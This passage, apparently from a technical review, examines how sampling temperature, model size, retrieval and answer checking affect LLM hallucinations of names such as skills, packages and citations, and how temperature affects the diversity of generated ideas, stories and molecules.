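In a separate test on 4,000 prompts, the researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for models with web search. The false-name rate improved little. One prompt described a skill for troubleshooting Retell AI, a service for building voice agents. The skill's real name was "retellai-common-errors". Across the temperatures, GLM-4.5 gave four different names:

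- retellai-troubleshooting
- retellai-troubleshooter
- fix-retell-ai
- retellai-debug

All four describe the skill well, but none is its name. For a skill called "monitoring-cpu-usage", the same model alternated between "cpu-performance-monitor" and "cpu-performance-analyzer". A skill's author could have chosen any of these phrases, and the model can't tell which from the description. Sampling at a higher temperature therefore mostly produces other reasonable paraphrases, and a model that has never seen the real name is unlikely to guess it.

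### How often the same false name returns

Yuan and colleagues also ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven configurations. For each prompt that produced false names, they counted how often the most common one appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common false name in 7.8 of ten runs on average, and in all ten runs for 53% of these prompts. The open-weight models gave theirs in only 1.5 to 2.0 runs on average.

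Abstention could account for the greater volatility that Yuan and colleagues report in the open-weight models. In the main test, these models returned no name for 69% to 82% of prompts. A model that returns no name in eight of ten runs can give the same name at most twice. The count is also at least one, because the main false name must have appeared at least once. The share of non-empty answers that contained the name would be a better measure of persistence.

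Different models sometimes invent the same name, as when six of them produced "classification-model-builder". But most false names came from only one configuration, so agreement between models could be used to test whether a name is real.

### Supplying real names and requiring agreement

Retrieval had a much larger effect than temperature. For each of 2,000 prompts, Yuan and colleagues found the ten skills whose descriptions best matched the request. They put their names in the prompt and told the model to recommend only from that list. The average false-name rate fell from 40.8% to 3.2%.

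| Model | False names, no retrieval | False names, with retrieval | Correct skill named, no retrieval | Correct skill named, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 16.0% |

The last two columns cover only prompts for which a correct skill was known to exist. Retrieval helped the two weaker models find it but made the two stronger ones worse at it. Even with retrieval, no model named the correct skill more than 16.0% of the time.

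Yuan and colleagues report that the share of prompts with no name fell from 73.9% to 68.0% with retrieval, so the models answered slightly more often. These figures do not support their conclusion that retrieval makes agents safer mainly because they answer less. The models must often have recommended a real but wrong skill. If the correct skill was missing from the list of ten, a model that followed its instructions could not name it.

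Asking the models to review their own answers was less effective. It reduced the average false-name rate only to 33.2%, while the share of prompts with no name rose to 87.4%. Ministral-3's false-name rate rose from 61.3% to 65.0%.

The agreement test needs no registry. It accepts a name only if at least two configurations produce it, which removed 92.8% of the false names but kept only 44.8% of the real ones. Requiring three removed more than 98% of the false names but kept only 21.9% of the real ones.

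The 92.8% figure counts each distinct name once. Names that several configurations share also come up more often, and they made up 15.3% of all false recommendations. By that count, requiring a name to appear in two configurations would remove about 85% of the false recommendations a user might see. The configurations were also not fully independent, because three used GPT-5.4-mini and two used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

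### Legal cases, research papers and code

Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test covers names that are harder to look up, such as court cases and research papers. Each conversation has three turns, and the model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judge with web search checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. Fan and colleagues ran two models without web search at more than one temperature.

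| Subject | GLM-4.7, T=0 | GLM-4.7, T=0.6 | GLM-4.7, T=1 | Claude Opus 4.5, T=0 | Claude Opus 4.5, T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 67.7% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Research questions | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Medical guidelines | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Code | 59.2% | 60.3% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Average | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

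Between T=0 and T=1, the average rate rose by 0.4 points for GLM and fell by 0.4 points for Claude. The largest gap in any subject was 4.8 points, for GLM on legal cases, where the rate fell before it rose. Each subject had only 100 conversations, or 200 for code, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The programming language mattered far more than the temperature, with GLM's error rate on code ranging from 42.0% for Python to 73.3% for Scala.

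These results are weaker evidence about invented citations than they appear, because they do not separate faulty references from real sources that do not support the claim. On research questions, 83.9% of Claude's claims lacked support from the cited source, which accounts for almost all of its 84.0% hallucination rate. In 38.6% of claims, the reference itself was faulty, meaning that it did not exist or had a wrong detail such as the year. Nearly all of those claims must have lacked support as well, so Claude could have invented many more papers at T=1, or many fewer, with almost no change in the overall rate.

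Fan and colleagues report faulty references and unsupported claims separately for web search. On research questions, search reduced faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. The models were better at finding real papers than at describing them correctly, since even with search, 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's lacked support from the cited source.

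A smaller experiment used 350 short questions, some about obscure but real papers and artworks and others, with the same wording, about made-up ones. The models gave false details more often about the real items and declined to answer more often about the made-up ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper appears in the training data just enough to encourage a guess. For a user looking for references, the risk of false details may be greatest on specialized topics, where real papers exist but the training data contains little about them.

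Faulty references can also persist within a conversation, because the model continues from its own earlier answers. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared in later turns, depending on the model.

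## Whether smaller models suffer more than larger ones

In the package experiments, switching between T=1 and greedy decoding changed the error rates of the smallest models most, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them. The common claim that a high temperature hurts small models most combines two statements that need separate evidence. One is that small models make more entity errors at any temperature, and the other is that their errors rise faster as the temperature rises.

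### Level and slope

The table shows two imaginary pairs of models. In both pairs, the small model makes far more errors at each temperature.

| Model | Errors at T=0 | Errors at T=1 | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, small | 30% | 31% | 1 | 3% |
| Pair A, large | 6% | 9% | 3 | 50% |
| Pair B, small | 20% | 30% | 10 | 50% |
| Pair B, large | 4% | 6% | 2 | 50% |

In pair A, the small model has the higher error rate, but the large model's rate rises faster with temperature. In pair B, the small model's error rate rises by five times as many percentage points as the large model's, but both rates rise by 50%, so the answer depends on the measure. The rise in points is more useful for estimating how many extra wrong names will reach users, while the relative rise is more useful for judging whether a model has lost its advantage.

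Which model suffers more can depend on whether the increase in errors is measured in percentage points or relative to the model's original error rate. In Lee and colleagues' early study of named entities, switching from greedy decoding to random sampling raised the smallest model's error rate by slightly more percentage points than the largest model's. In relative terms, however, the smallest model's rate rose by 31% and the largest model's by 59%.

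That study varied top-p rather than temperature. No adequate study appears to have varied temperature across a wide range of model sizes and counted hallucinated entities. Djire and colleagues' package test comes closest, but none of its models had more than 8 billion parameters. Most other studies of model size measure accuracy, which can fall for reasons unrelated to invented names.

### Where each size band breaks down

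Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison by size in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*. They tested 12 open-weight models: five small (1 to 4 billion parameters), four medium (6 to 13 billion) and three large (40 to 80 billion). Each model answered every question three times at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p fixed at 0.9. The questions covered six abilities, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers for three of them.

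The result was clearest in instruction-following, where scores hardly changed up to T=1 and then fell abruptly. The fall came at a temperature of 1.0 to 1.3 for small models, 1.3 to 1.6 for medium models, and 1.6 to 1.9 for large models, whose fall was milder. In summarization, medium models broke down at about 1.7, while large models showed no clear breaking point. In creative writing, small models declined markedly at T=1, but medium and large models did so only at about 1.7.

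Li and colleagues also report the range of scores across temperatures as a percentage. The table gives this figure for the most sensitive model in each band.

| Ability | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
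| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Summarization | 154% | 89% | 4% |

These figures exaggerate the effect of size. The small band has five models and the large band only three, so the small band has more chances to include an extreme case. The ranges are also relative, so the same loss in points looks bigger for a model with low scores. In translation, small models averaged 4.72 on a 100-point scale and large ones 11.55. Li and colleagues describe the declines in translation as comparable across all models, even though the table shows 192% for the small band and 77% for the large one.

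Neither problem accounts for the result for instruction-following. Scores in the small band, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.26 across models and temperatures, compared with 0.02 in the large band.

It is less clear what kind of errors the small models made. On causal reasoning, they scored about seven points above random guessing at most temperatures, so a range of 146% implies that at least one of them fell well below guessing. That suggests it stopped giving usable answers, rather than choosing wrong ones. The summarization score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. It measures word overlap with a reference summary, so garbled text and a fluent summary with invented names would both lower it.

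The bands also differ in age. Most of the small models date from 2024, while the medium and large bands include Llama 2 models from July 2023. If newer training methods make models more tolerant of high temperatures, the study understates the benefit of size. It could overstate that benefit if they make models less tolerant.

Li and colleagues extended the test to T=4 with one model from each band, and the larger models again tolerated higher temperatures. All the main tests used models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, but rerunning the three models at 16 bits gave similarly shaped curves.

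### An earlier test with multiple-choice questions

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) found that temperature had no significant effect on accuracy between T=0 and T=1. The study gave nine models a 100-question exam in subjects such as science, law and medicine, and each model answered every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures in that range. Only GPT-3.5 was tested above T=1. Its accuracy dropped rapidly and reached zero at about T=1.6, when its text had become incoherent. The study therefore cannot show whether larger models would have broken down only at higher temperatures.

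The lack of a significant effect below T=1 is weaker evidence than it appears. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by rank and treats them as independent. If the groups were independent and temperature had no effect, the test statistic would average 10. It was below 4 for seven of the nine models, probably because every temperature used the same questions, which differ greatly in difficulty, and the test treats those differences as noise. The test could easily miss a loss of a few points, and most of the models showed a gradual decline. The paired comparison described earlier would have been more sensitive.

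The study includes only one pair of models from the same family that differ in size. Llama 2 70B showed no sign of an effect of temperature (p = 0.96), while Llama 2 7B came closer to showing one than any other model (p = 0.07). But the 7B model did no better than random guessing, and 39% of its answers were in the wrong format. Renze and Guven attribute its lower p-value to the all-or-nothing answers of greedy decoding rather than to a loss of accuracy.

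*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) found that raising the temperature had no effect on the models' first answers, but lowered GPT-3.5's performance when it reviewed and revised its own work. GPT-4 was more robust, though the two models differ in much more than size. A temperature effect that does not show up in a single answer may therefore appear in a task with several steps.

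### How well models keep the answers they know

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) selected questions separately for each of five models so that all started at 100% accuracy. From each of three datasets, they chose 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at T=0 without supplied documents. They then asked each question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0.

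Accuracy fell for every model, most steeply for Llama 3B and Llama 8B, which in some cases lost more than 60% of their accuracy. Qwen 14B and GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, lost less.

The researchers summarize each fact's stability in one score. Let t be the first temperature at which the right answer appears in fewer than half of the ten runs, and let H be the model's uncertainty at T=0, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the calculation is

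f = (1 − H)(t + 1) − H / (t + 1)

score = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

An answer that never drops below half by T=2 receives a score of 1.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.761 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.812 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.855 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.923 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.935 |

Within each family, the larger model is more robust, but this doesn't hold across families, since Qwen 3B scores higher than Llama 8B. The scale also has a large jump that the averages don't show. Under the formula, an answer that first fails at T=2 scores at most 0.80, while one that survives at T=2 scores 1. At least two-thirds of Qwen 14B's answers must have survived at T=2 to produce its average.

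This is the best available evidence that small models lose accuracy on factual questions faster than large ones as temperature rises. It may understate the difference, because each model had its own set of questions, and those a small model can answer are probably easier. But it does not measure how often small models invent names, because a wrong answer could be another real name, a made-up one or a meaningless fragment.

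Names were the least stable type of answer for every model, and numbers were the most stable. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is because a name usually takes more tokens than a year, which fits the earlier arithmetic for multi-token names. They also report that some larger models did worse than Llama 3B on questions about people. But they ranked each model's answers only against its own other answers, so this shows only that names were a larger share of the weak answers in those models than in Llama 3B. A larger model could still be more reliable on names.

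### Large models that are sensitive too

Roig's document test is the most direct evidence against a simple rule that smaller models suffer more. At 32,000 tokens, the accuracy gap between the best and worst temperatures was 8.77 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.89 points for Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than a hundred times larger. The 3B model's best accuracy was about 43% and the 405B model's was about 85%. Moving from the best temperature to the worst would therefore increase the 3B model's errors by roughly 15% and the 405B model's by roughly half.

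Other large models in the same test were much steadier, with gaps of 1.28 points for GLM 4.5, 1.25 for Qwen3 235B and 3.20 for DeepSeek V3. Llama 405B is therefore an exception among the largest models, but it shows that size alone does not guarantee stability.

Roig also concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. The lowest rates for Qwen3 models with 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters were 27%, 21%, 21% and 20%, respectively, and Llama 3.1 70B fabricated more often than Llama 3.1 8B. Size still seems to matter, however. Every model with fewer than 80 billion parameters fabricated answers to more than 20% of the probes. Rates varied greatly among models with at least 80 billion parameters, but seven of them had rates below 10%.

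More recent tests also find differences that do not closely track model size. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for answers based on a supplied text changed by no more than 0.02 between T=0 and T=1, but the score of Falcon-7B, an older small model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the success rate of Ministral-3 14B on engineering tasks fell from 54% to 42%, while the rates of two Gemma 4 models barely changed. The study attributes this stability partly to the models' design, since Gemma 4's recommended settings include temperatures above 1 for creative tasks.

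A model can also be stable on average but vary widely on individual tasks. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) compared T=0 with a higher temperature on 12 sets of puzzles and describes the effect as slight. For DeepSeek V3, the differences ranged from 27.1 points in one direction to 13.5 in the other, but averaged 0.3 points. Comparing a large and a small model on just one set could therefore have supported almost any conclusion about which suffers more.

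### Why a larger model might tolerate a higher temperature

Larger models tend to give the right token more probability, like the sure model described earlier, and this alone can move the breaking point. Suppose that n wrong tokens are equally likely and that their combined odds against the right token are O at T=1. By the formula given earlier, their combined odds at temperature T are n^(1 − 1/T) × O^(1/T). Setting this equal to 1 gives the temperature at which a wrong token becomes as likely as the right one:

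T = 1 + ln(1/O) / ln(n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses 10,000 wrong tokens. Its last column shows what happens with a top-p of 0.9 applied after the temperature. No wrong token can then get through until the right token's probability falls below 90%.

| Right token's probability at T=1 | Wrong token as likely as the right one, no filter | Wrong tokens start to pass a top-p of 0.9 |
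|---|---|---|
| 90% | T=1.24 | T=1.00 |
| 99% | T=1.50 | T=1.21 |
| 99.9% | T=1.75 | T=1.41 |
| 99.99% | T=2.00 | T=1.61 |

Each tenfold cut in the chance of error at T=1 raises the temperature in the last column by about 0.2. The example is much simpler than a real model, but as in Li and colleagues' results on instruction-following, performance is flat up to T=1 and then drops suddenly, and the more confident model fails at a higher temperature.

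The formula does not include model size, however. Anything that concentrates probability on the right token would have the same effect, such as more training on similar questions, a different kind of training, or a document that contains the answer.

### Training, default settings and limits on the score

Training can change how concentrated a model's answers are without changing the model's size. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model, all with 7 billion parameters. The versions shared a base model but differed in post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, all at T=0.6, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

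The Think version, trained to reason step by step, kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the Instruct version, trained to answer directly, kept 34%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, kept 93% on average.

When the models lost diversity depended on their training data. Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity when it learned to imitate example answers, which came from only two other models. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and it had lost 38% at that point. It lost another 23% in the next stage, which trained it to prefer the better of two answers.

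Comparisons across sizes are hard to interpret when the models also differ in post-training, because a large model that has had more of it may be steadier for reasons unrelated to its size. In Roig's results, the original Qwen3 4B had a lowest fabrication rate of 57%, while Qwen3 4B 2507, a later version of the same size with different training, had one of 25%. This update made more difference than going from 8 to 235 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family.

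Default settings can also distort comparisons. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a test of mental imagery, Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models had to run at T=1, while the researchers set Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.1. Gemini did much worse than the other leading reasoning models, and the researchers wondered whether the low temperature was responsible. They later tested Gemini 3 Pro at 0.1, 0.55 and 1 and found no significant difference. That makes temperature a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Gemini 3 Pro is a different model.

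Using T=0 for every model would not necessarily solve this problem, because a shared temperature can favour one kind of model. In the engineering study, GPT-OSS-20B did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned first, while most of the models that answered directly did worse.

Scores near the top or bottom of the scale also make it hard to compare how temperature affects different models. Llama 2 7B was already guessing on Renze and Guven's exam, so a higher temperature could hardly reduce its accuracy unless the model stopped giving usable answers. A model that is right 97% of the time loses only three points if its error rate doubles. A fair test of whether accuracy falls faster in smaller models as temperature rises would compare models from one family with the same post-training, using questions that they answer correctly at similar, moderate rates.

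### Little to lose and little to gain

A model that puts most of its probability on one answer is less affected by a higher temperature, which helps when that answer is right. When it is wrong, repeated sampling is also less likely to produce the correct one. If a model gives one answer with 99% probability, 16 attempts have only a 15% chance of producing any other answer. If the probability is 60%, a different answer is almost certain to appear.

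Karouzos and colleagues measured the potential gain on school maths problems by taking the most common of 16 answers.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Accuracy with greedy decoding | Gain from taking the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 56% | 24 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50–61% | 22–26 points |
| Think | 93% | 0.4 points |

Every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Think was right 93% of the time, so a perfect method of choosing among its answers could have added only about four points, compared with about 40 for the base model. Since all these models are the same size, the difference comes from training. A large model would show the same pattern if its training had made its answers similarly concentrated.

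Li and colleagues found a comparable pattern across sizes when they used software to choose a temperature for each question instead of using T=1. Average accuracy on three language-understanding tests rose from 25% to 49% for Llama 1B and from 60% to 61% for Llama 8B, and stayed at 59% for Mixtral 8x7B. Most of the 1B model's gain came from yes-or-no questions about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 20% to only the 50% expected from random guessing, so the better temperature probably helped mainly by making its answers usable.

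## Why more varied answers help some tasks and not others

A writer who asks a model for ten story ideas may welcome the variety that a higher temperature brings. A programmer who asks for a software package may get the name of one that does not exist. The case for raising the temperature rests on three premises:

1. A higher temperature makes answers differ in meaning as well as in wording.
2. Some of the new answers are good ones that the model would otherwise have missed.
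3. Something selects the good answers, such as a checker, a vote or a person.

The argument needs all three, and each is true of some tasks and false of others.

### Does a higher temperature change what answers mean?

Later researchers mostly cite *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2024) as a caution. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) cites it for the finding that methods such as raising the temperature do not necessarily make output more diverse, but do reduce quality or coherence. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) cites a different result, that temperature had no significant correlation with cohesion, meaning how well the parts of a text fit together.

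Deng and colleagues tested several temperatures in their study of fitness products. At each temperature, they ran 99 sessions in which GPT-4o generated ten ideas. They then sorted every idea by the fitness goal it serves, the psychological need it meets and the form of the product. There are 28 categories across these three dimensions, which allow 810 combinations.

| Source of the 990 ideas | Categories covered | Combinations covered |
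|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, T=1 | 22 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, T=1.5 | 23 | 97 |
| People | 28 | 209 |

Raising the temperature to 1.5 closed about 7% of the gap in combinations. The ideas at T=1.5 also covered 23 categories, one more than at T=1, but the extra category may have nothing to do with temperature, because a separate labelling of the T=1 ideas for the main analysis also found 23. At T=2, the output was often too garbled for the researchers to sort reliably.

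Many earlier studies measured variety with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that software can compare. Deng and colleagues object that embeddings reflect wording as well as ideas. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while the model's suggestions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71. Raising the temperature changes the wording, so a measure based on embeddings could count a rephrased idea as a new one.

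Most of the gap between people and GPT-4o appeared in their first ideas. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average and GPT-4o's covered 8.7. After that, both added new categories at almost the same rate, about one per idea. This fits the explanation that separate sessions all start from the same pooled knowledge. The first ideas of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model that does not accept a temperature setting, covered only 4.2 categories.

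Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found a similarly small effect in fiction. They generated ten stories for each of 100 prompts and measured the average embedding distance between stories for the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | T=0.8 | T=1 | T=1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.138 |
| The same model, retrained for variety | 0.215 | 0.226 | 0.236 |

Human-written stories for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 closed about 12% of the gap between the ordinary model's stories and the human ones, and some of that could come from changes in wording. At T=1, ten of the model's stories covered, on average, only about two of the study's nine genres.

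In the retrained model, a higher temperature made the characters' names, the style and the tone slightly more varied but left the range of genres almost unchanged. New names are harmless in a story but unwanted in a summary of a contract.

Tan and colleagues measured meaning more directly. They had models solve practical puzzles, develop research ideas and write stories one step at a time. At each step they sampled ten possible continuations, grouped those that meant the same thing and calculated the semantic entropy:

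H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of all the continuations with meaning C. The score is 0 if all ten mean the same and rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. It increased with temperature across the models they tested, so the first premise is right about the direction of the effect. The idea and story studies suggest that the effect is small.

Semantic entropy began as a way to detect hallucinations. If a question has one right answer and a model's answers vary widely in meaning, those answers are probably unreliable. Tan and colleagues use semantic entropy to measure creativity instead, because an open-ended question has many acceptable answers and high variety can be a merit.

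### Does the variety include good answers?

Variety and quality were only weakly related in Tan and colleagues' three tasks. On the practical puzzles, the early small model Vicuna 7B had a semantic entropy of 2.19 and a quality score of 0.22, while GPT-4o had 2.08 and 0.63. The relationship may be weak partly because semantic entropy left little room for models to differ in measured variety. With ten continuations, its maximum is about 2.3 if the formula uses natural logarithms, and nearly every model averaged above 2 on the puzzles.

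Tan and colleagues also found no discernible effect of temperature on the quality of the finished solutions. This is limited evidence that temperature doesn't matter, because they built each solution from the most probable continuation at every step. Most of the less probable samples were therefore left out of the solutions that were judged.

A chemistry study provides a better test because software can check the answers. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. They measured how many strings described a chemically possible molecule, how many met the condition in the prompt, and how much the molecules differed in structure.

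In the temperature test, LLaMA3-8B was prompted for molecules that would be easy to synthesize, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Structural diversity rose over almost the whole range, although the share of non-duplicate molecules dipped slightly after 1.25. The shares of possible and suitable molecules improved a little up to about T=1, but both were noticeably lower at 1.25 and 1.5. The test covered only one small model and one condition, so the turning point may differ for other models or conditions.

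This result does not carry over directly to package names. Tao and colleagues gave credit for molecules missing from their reference collection, since a molecule only has to obey the rules of chemistry and meet the request, and an unrecorded one may be a discovery. A package has to be in the registry already, so an unrecorded name is always an error.

Variety also helps little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Tao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for molecules that bind to particular proteins, first with no examples and then with ten. The last two columns of the table count only molecules that were successful, new and not duplicates of one another.

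| Target protein | Successful, no examples | Successful, ten examples | Successful, new and distinct, no examples | Successful, new and distinct, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRD2 | 15.0% | 54.2% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| JNK3 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 9.2% |
| GSK3β | 3.2% | 69.8% | 3.2% | 11.2% |

Without examples, the molecules were highly diverse for all three proteins, but hardly any were predicted to bind to JNK3 or GSK3β. The examples supplied information that random variation had not, but also led to many near-copies. Tao and colleagues call the gain in new and distinct successes marginal, which is fair for DRD2, but the share of such successes more than tripled for GSK3β and rose fifteenfold for JNK3.

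Larger models could benefit more from variety here than smaller ones. LLaMA3-70B wrote almost no impossible molecules but repeated itself so often that only 20.5% of its output was successful, new and distinct, compared with 55.6% for LLaMA3-8B. A higher temperature might reduce the repetition without much loss of accuracy, but Tao and colleagues varied the temperature only for the 8B model, so they did not test this.

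In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) asked LLaMA3-8B trivia questions with at least three accepted answers, repeating each question 50 times. They report that both the number of distinct correct answers and the share of wrong answers increased between T=0.6 and T=1.

The number of distinct correct answers may exaggerate the benefit. These questions come from TriviaQA, where the accepted answers are mostly alternative names for the same thing. He and colleagues used embeddings to decide which answers were distinct, so two ways of writing one person's name could count as two answers. A user who wanted that name would gain nothing from the second version but would still face the higher risk of a wrong answer.

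### How a constraint changes the value of variety

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of variety in answers using CREATE, a set of 931 questions that ask for as many connections as possible between two things. For example, one question is what connects the racing driver Sebastian Vettel with someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A possible answer is that Vettel drove for Toro Rosso, that Max Verstappen also drove for Toro Rosso, and that Verstappen is Piquet's partner. This chain is called a path, and each statement in it is a link.

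The quality of a path u is

f(u) = 𝟙[every link is true] × min σ(link)

The first factor is 1 if every link is true and 0 otherwise. The second is the specificity of the weakest link, from 1 to 5. Having the same nationality is a weak link because millions of people share it, while having the same stepfather is a strong one. The score for a whole list of paths is

s = max Σᵢ γ^(i−1) × f(uᵢ) × dᵢ

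where dᵢ is the distance, from 0 to 1, between path i and the most similar path before it, and γ is a discount for later items. The first path has a distance of 1, and the maximum is over all possible orders of the list.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a list has two true paths, with specificities 4 and 3 and a distance of 0.8 between them. The score is 4 + 0.9 × 3 × 0.8 = 6.16. The table shows the effect of adding a third path.

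| Third path | Specificity of weakest link | Distance from the others | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and completely different | 3 | 1 | 8.64 |
| True, but a close copy of the first | 4 | almost 0 | 6.16 |
| Completely different, but with one false link | 5 | 1 | 6.16 |

The third option scores no higher than a copy here because f multiplies its novelty by zero, though in a story it might be the most interesting option. A higher temperature therefore raises the score only if it produces new paths faster than it breaks links, and longer paths have more links that can break.

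The formula also does not penalize false paths. Ten good paths would score the same with or without 90 false ones, which effectively assumes that someone has already removed the false ones. That assumption may be reasonable for a researcher who checks every suggestion, apart from the time checking takes. The score would be a poor guide for a programmer who installs the first package on the list.

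Wadhwa and colleagues' filter is also imperfect. They use a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge whether links are true, so a plausible false path can get the full score. They also ran all the models that answer without reasoning at T=0.7 to keep the comparison fair, so the differences between those models don't show how temperature affects scores.

He and colleagues weigh variety against error in a different way:

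score = w × C + (1 − w) × (1 − H)

where C is the number of distinct correct answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, H is the share of wrong answers and w is the weight on variety. This formula does charge for errors, but it lets variety pay for them. With equal weights, a model that went from C=0.2 and H=0.1 to C=0.6 and H=0.4 would improve from 0.55 to 0.60, although it made four times as many errors. Someone who needs a single reliable name would not accept that exchange.

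### Coverage, checkers and votes

If a model can be asked several times, the relevant quantity may be coverage, the chance that at least one answer is correct. For a question that the model gets right with probability p on each independent attempt, the coverage of k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the earlier arithmetic, the confidently wrong model gave the right name 5% of the time at T=1 and 6.5% at T=1.5. The table shows the expected results of ten attempts, with ties in the vote broken at random.

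| Outcome | T=1 | T=1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 5% | 6.5% |
| At least one of ten answers is right | 40% | 49% |
| The most common of ten answers is right | 0.1% | 3% |

With a reliable checker, the higher temperature helps because it cuts the attempts needed for 95% coverage from 59 to 45. Without a checker, a single answer is still nearly always wrong, and a vote does worse than a single random answer because the most common wrong name usually wins.

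More votes would not help, because temperature leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. For a one-token name, a large enough vote picks the same name as greedy decoding at any temperature. Voting can beat greedy decoding when there are many ways to reach the right answer and the wrong answers differ from one another. This often happens in mathematics, where different methods can give the same number, and it may explain why voting helped the base version of Olmo 3 so much in the experiments by Karouzos and colleagues.

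Agreement between different models is another possible filter, and it removed most of the false skill names in the earlier study. It differs from a vote among one model's answers because the most common error can differ from model to model.

The case for a high temperature is strongest when answers can be checked easily and accurately. One example is sampling many solutions to a programming problem and running tests on each. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means using extra computation while a model answers. Suppose that a model is unsure on half the questions, giving the right name a probability of 60% at T=1 as in the earlier arithmetic, and confidently wrong on the other half, like the second model there.

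| Method | T=0.5 | T=1 | T=1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checker | 49.7% | 32.5% | 17.1% |
| Ten answers and a perfect checker | 52.5% | 70.1% | 72.5% |

For the same model and questions, the best temperature for a single answer is the worst for ten checked answers. On the unsure questions, ten attempts at T=1.5 still include the right name 96% of the time, so the checker can correct nearly all of the errors that the high temperature adds. On the confidently wrong questions, most attempts at the low temperature repeat the same wrong name.

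Karouzos and colleagues found large potential gains from repeated sampling on maths problems, but they sampled only at T=0.6. Their results therefore support drawing several answers rather than using a particularly high temperature.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and an average success rate can include questions that the model never gets right. If p is 10% for half the questions and zero for the rest, the average is 5%, but ten attempts cover only 33% of the questions, not the 40% that the formula gives for p = 5%. Even with a perfect checker, more attempts would never raise coverage above half.

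The rarer the right answers are, the more accurate the checker has to be. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are right, about 84% of the answers it accepts are right. If only 0.6% of attempts are right, as with GPT-3.5's molecules for JNK3, about 38% of the accepted answers are right. The checker in that study was a model that predicts binding, so a chemist would still have to test the accepted molecules in a laboratory.

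A checker may also test only part of what the user needs. For example, a registry lookup can confirm that a package exists but not that it suits the task. The chance that a real but unsuitable name passes the check grows with the number of attempts.

In open-ended writing, a reader usually chooses among the answers and can enjoy several different ones and ignore the rest. But the answers still have to meet the reader's standards. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared their retrained model with one trained by another method, DDPO. The two models were fairly close in variety by automatic measures, but fewer than 2% of the DDPO stories were complete. Human raters scored sets of five stories from 1 to 5.

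| Training method | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
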